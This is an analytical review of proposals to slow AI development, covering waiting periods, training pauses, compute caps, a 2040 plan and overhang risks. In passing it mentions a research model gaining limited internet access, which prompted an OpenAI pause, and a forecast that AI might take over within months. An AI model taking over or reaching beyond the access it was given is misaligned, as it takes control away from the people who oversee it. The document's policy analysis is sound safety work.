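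Detailed models give even smaller delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of the intelligence explosion. In that model, a 60-day wait between generations delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because research continued with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits he proposed would not delay superintelligence by that much.

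The AI Futures Project's own figures are similar. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model.

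So the first milestone is delayed by about one waiting period, even though many models would have to wait before then. While people still do much of the research, a two-month-old model is nearly as useful as the newest one, so waiting for the newest slows research very little. The wait slows research more once each new model is a much better researcher than the last. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore treats waiting periods as a way to slow progress over the longer term. It proposes combining them with a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research, which slows work immediately.

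The effect of a delay also depends on what has to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue throughout. The paper rejects a ban on training the next version during the wait, partly because developers would keep inventing better methods and apply them all when the ban ended. A ban would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

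### Pauses in training

Anthropic recently tried a delay of this second kind, putting off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. In Lifland's model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, a pass-through of about 0.06, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so low because other research continued during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use methods it did not have in November. However, the company gained more than three days of safety work, because a delay can provide weeks for a particular safety task even if the endpoint hardly moves. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

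OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are harder to assess. Axios reported in August that the company would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which began after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Going by these descriptions, staff could still write code, study earlier results and experiment with weaker models during both pauses.

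Together the pauses lasted about three and a half weeks. If the interrupted training was on the critical path and nobody could do anything useful in the meantime, OpenAI lost nearly all of that time. If researchers spent the pauses preparing better training runs, it may have lost only a few days. OpenAI has since adopted precautions, including training its frontier models without live internet access, that could matter more than either pause. If they slow progress by even 2%, OpenAI will lose another two weeks over two years. Rivals kept working, so the effect on the date of the explosion also depends on whether OpenAI would have got there first.

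### Stopping the growth of computing power

A government could also let all research continue but stop companies from adding chips. The AI Futures Project simulated this in an earlier version of its model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. In the simulation, computing power for experiments and training stops growing from a chosen date, but developers keep what they already have.

| Growth in computing power | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
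|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 2031 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 2035 |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | after 2044 |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays the automation of coding by about nine years, while stopping it in 2029 delays it by only one. A stop has almost no effect at first, because researchers keep the chips they already have and fall behind only as they miss the chips they would have received. A stop in 2029 leaves little time for that to happen before coding is automated, but it still lengthens the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 1.3 years to about 4.

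Lifland explained the size of the effect by noting that about half of progress in the model comes from larger training runs, and that half stops immediately without new chips. The other half comes from better software, which depends on research effort. Tenfold more computing power for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. On that basis, more computing power accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in effort, and more staff account for the rest. Without new chips, software progress would therefore slow towards 30% of its normal pace. Over the first dozen years it averages about half its normal pace, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of normal. This estimate leaves out the growing share of the work done by AI, which would reduce the slowdown, and the shortage of experiments that would follow if AI supplied abundant coding labour. Lifland thought the two might roughly cancel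 out.

Ending growth in the supply of chips can delay the endpoint far more than pausing research for a year. In the earlier case, hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, research speed rises with the square root of the hardware supply, and the endpoint is two years away. If everybody stops research for a year while factories keep delivering chips, the endpoint comes only about five and a half months later, because researchers return to a much larger supply. If research continues but no new chips ever arrive, the endpoint comes about 15 months later. If the endpoint is instead five years away, ending chip deliveries delays it by more than 14 years. The delay is longer because research falls further behind its original pace every year that the supply doesn't grow, whereas a pause removes only a fixed amount of working time.

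The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast since it ran its test, and now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A stop at the start of 2027 would come at most a year before that, so the run that stops in 2029 is probably the better guide to the effect of such a stop. Even that run may overestimate the delay to the first milestones.

A cap on research computing power acts faster because it takes away chips that developers already use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in the paper's illustration starts at 64%, so it would lose about three quarters of its research computing power. If a tenfold cut slows AI-run research sixfold, as estimated earlier, this cut would slow it about threefold.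 An explosion six months away would then be 18 months away, which matches the paper's estimate of a one-year delay.

### A plan that sets the date

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a deal between the major powers in which the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except the models, so that outsiders could check their safety work. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, said development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

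The purpose is to keep society from having to solve loss of control, mass unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems all at once. The group knows the politics are difficult, and in August it added rules that the United States could adopt alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rules would slow China down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. One option was to allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to do AI research, a far longer wait than Amodei's.

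Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how much time is needed for safety. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China were determined to race regardless.

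If the countries hold superintelligence back until 2040 by tightening their limits whenever progress runs ahead, a developer who finishes an early step a month sooner waits a month longer at a later one. Pass-through is therefore 0 by design. Under Amodei's fixed waits, by contrast, a month saved before a wait begins makes the wait end a month sooner. If the 2040 agreement lapsed, there would be some pass-through, and how much would depend on what developers had built up in the meantime.

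### Can a pause make the explosion faster?

Some people worry that a pause will build up an overhang and make the later explosion more abrupt. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a contribution to the 2023 pause debate, shows how this could happen. The model adds up the logarithms of three quantities: money invested in training, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency (capability per unit of computing power). The explosion starts when the total reaches a fixed level.

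Because that level is fixed, having less of one ingredient requires more of the others. Suppose a pause in software research leaves software efficiency 100 times lower than it would have been. The explosion then can't start until more spending and better chips have raised computing power 100-fold. By then there are many more chips to run AI researchers on, and those researchers very quickly find the many software improvements still undiscovered. The explosion therefore starts later but goes faster.

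The post illustrates this with extra investment, which the author expects to act much like a pause in software research. When developers use up the room for more investment three times as fast before the explosion, the explosion's top speed rises from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. When the model also includes the extra AI researchers that a larger training cluster can run, the top speed rises from 24 to 52. These numbers are not forecasts, since the author chose several inputs arbitrarily, including a hundredfold jump in the basic rate of improvement when the explosion starts. The author also warned that the post could be wrong in important ways. If investment would have reached its maximum before the explosion anyway, raising it early does not change the top speed.

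One reader objected that the model treats the room for more investment as fixed, when it was doubling every couple of years as the world spent more on AI chips. This undermines the warning that investing early leaves less room for later. But it makes a pause in training look worse, since the world's stock of unused chips would keep growing until the pause ended.

How worrying this is depends on how the pause ends and what it covers. AI Impacts holds that restricting training leads to rapid progress later only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can largely catch up. Governments could avoid the first condition by raising the limits gradually. A pause that also stopped chip production and research on algorithms would leave nothing to catch up with, and the same explosion would happen later. But it would be much harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs.

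In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah agreed that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time for safety research, but he counted smaller overhangs as a benefit. Another commenter thought this benefit was usually much smaller than the loss of time. The comparison depends on whether a month of safety research now is worth as much as a month near the end.

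### Early time and late time

If developers lose a month now, people get an extra month at today's level of AI. But with a pass-through of $p$, the time from here to the endpoint shrinks by $1 - p$ months. Let a month in that later period be worth $v$ times as much as a month now. The delay is then worthwhile if

$$v < \frac{1}{1 - p}$$

Under Christiano's half-year estimate, $p$ is 0.5, so the gain and loss from a delay balance when later years are worth twice as much as earlier ones. If they are worth three times as much, a year's delay now gains one year and loses the equivalent of a year and a half, so people who want more useful time should prefer to speed up. If $p$ is 0.85, later time has to be worth nearly seven times as much before a delay does more harm than good. If $p$ is 1, a delay takes nothing from the later period, so the value of later time makes no difference.

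There are good reasons to value late time more, since researchers can then test their methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, get more help from AI, and expect governments to pay attention. Stein-Perlman also puts particular weight on time near the end. But these reasons mainly support delaying late, when outside inputs have little time left to grow and pass-through is higher.

Nobody knows exactly when the explosion is close, though. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and resuming too early may not lengthen the critical period, and may even shorten it. It recommends brakes that governments can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate. Christiano now seems to think the critical period is very close. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Christiano thought AI might take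 over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This is compatible with his 2023 estimate, because a delay that could lose half its value over many years would lose much less over a few months.

Extra time near the end also has a downside. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the danger at each level for longer. Moving chips from customers to safety research instead leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early on lowers it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research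 did at most one percentage point better. The numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, but they show that doing more safety research in the time available can matter more than gaining extra time.

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom considers what would be best for people alive today, many of whom will die without the medical advances it could bring. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly until superintelligence is within reach and then pause briefly before using it fully. This is a strong version of the view that extra time is worth more later in development. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or end in a rush as developers exploit an overhang. It might also become a permanent ban,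 and it would prolong exposure to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.

One critic replied that most of these describe pauses that fail, so they aren't arguments against a pause that succeeds. The critic conceded that a pause in 2023 might have been too early, but thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to be. In the critic's view, a proper pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would have no fixed length, because countries would lift it only once they agreed that it was safe to continue or that the risk was worth taking. This reply is effective against the claim that every pause backfires, but it is less useful as advice to a government, which can't guarantee that its pause will succeed and has to judge how likely it is to fail.

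A pause could also delay the endpoint by more than its own length. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once investors had lost confidence. After a pause, AI would advance only through the slow improvement of chips. Pass-through would then be above 1, and the pause would add time both before and after the next generation. Someone who wants as much time as possible to prepare would welcome this. wolajacy sees it as the main reason not to pause, believing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.
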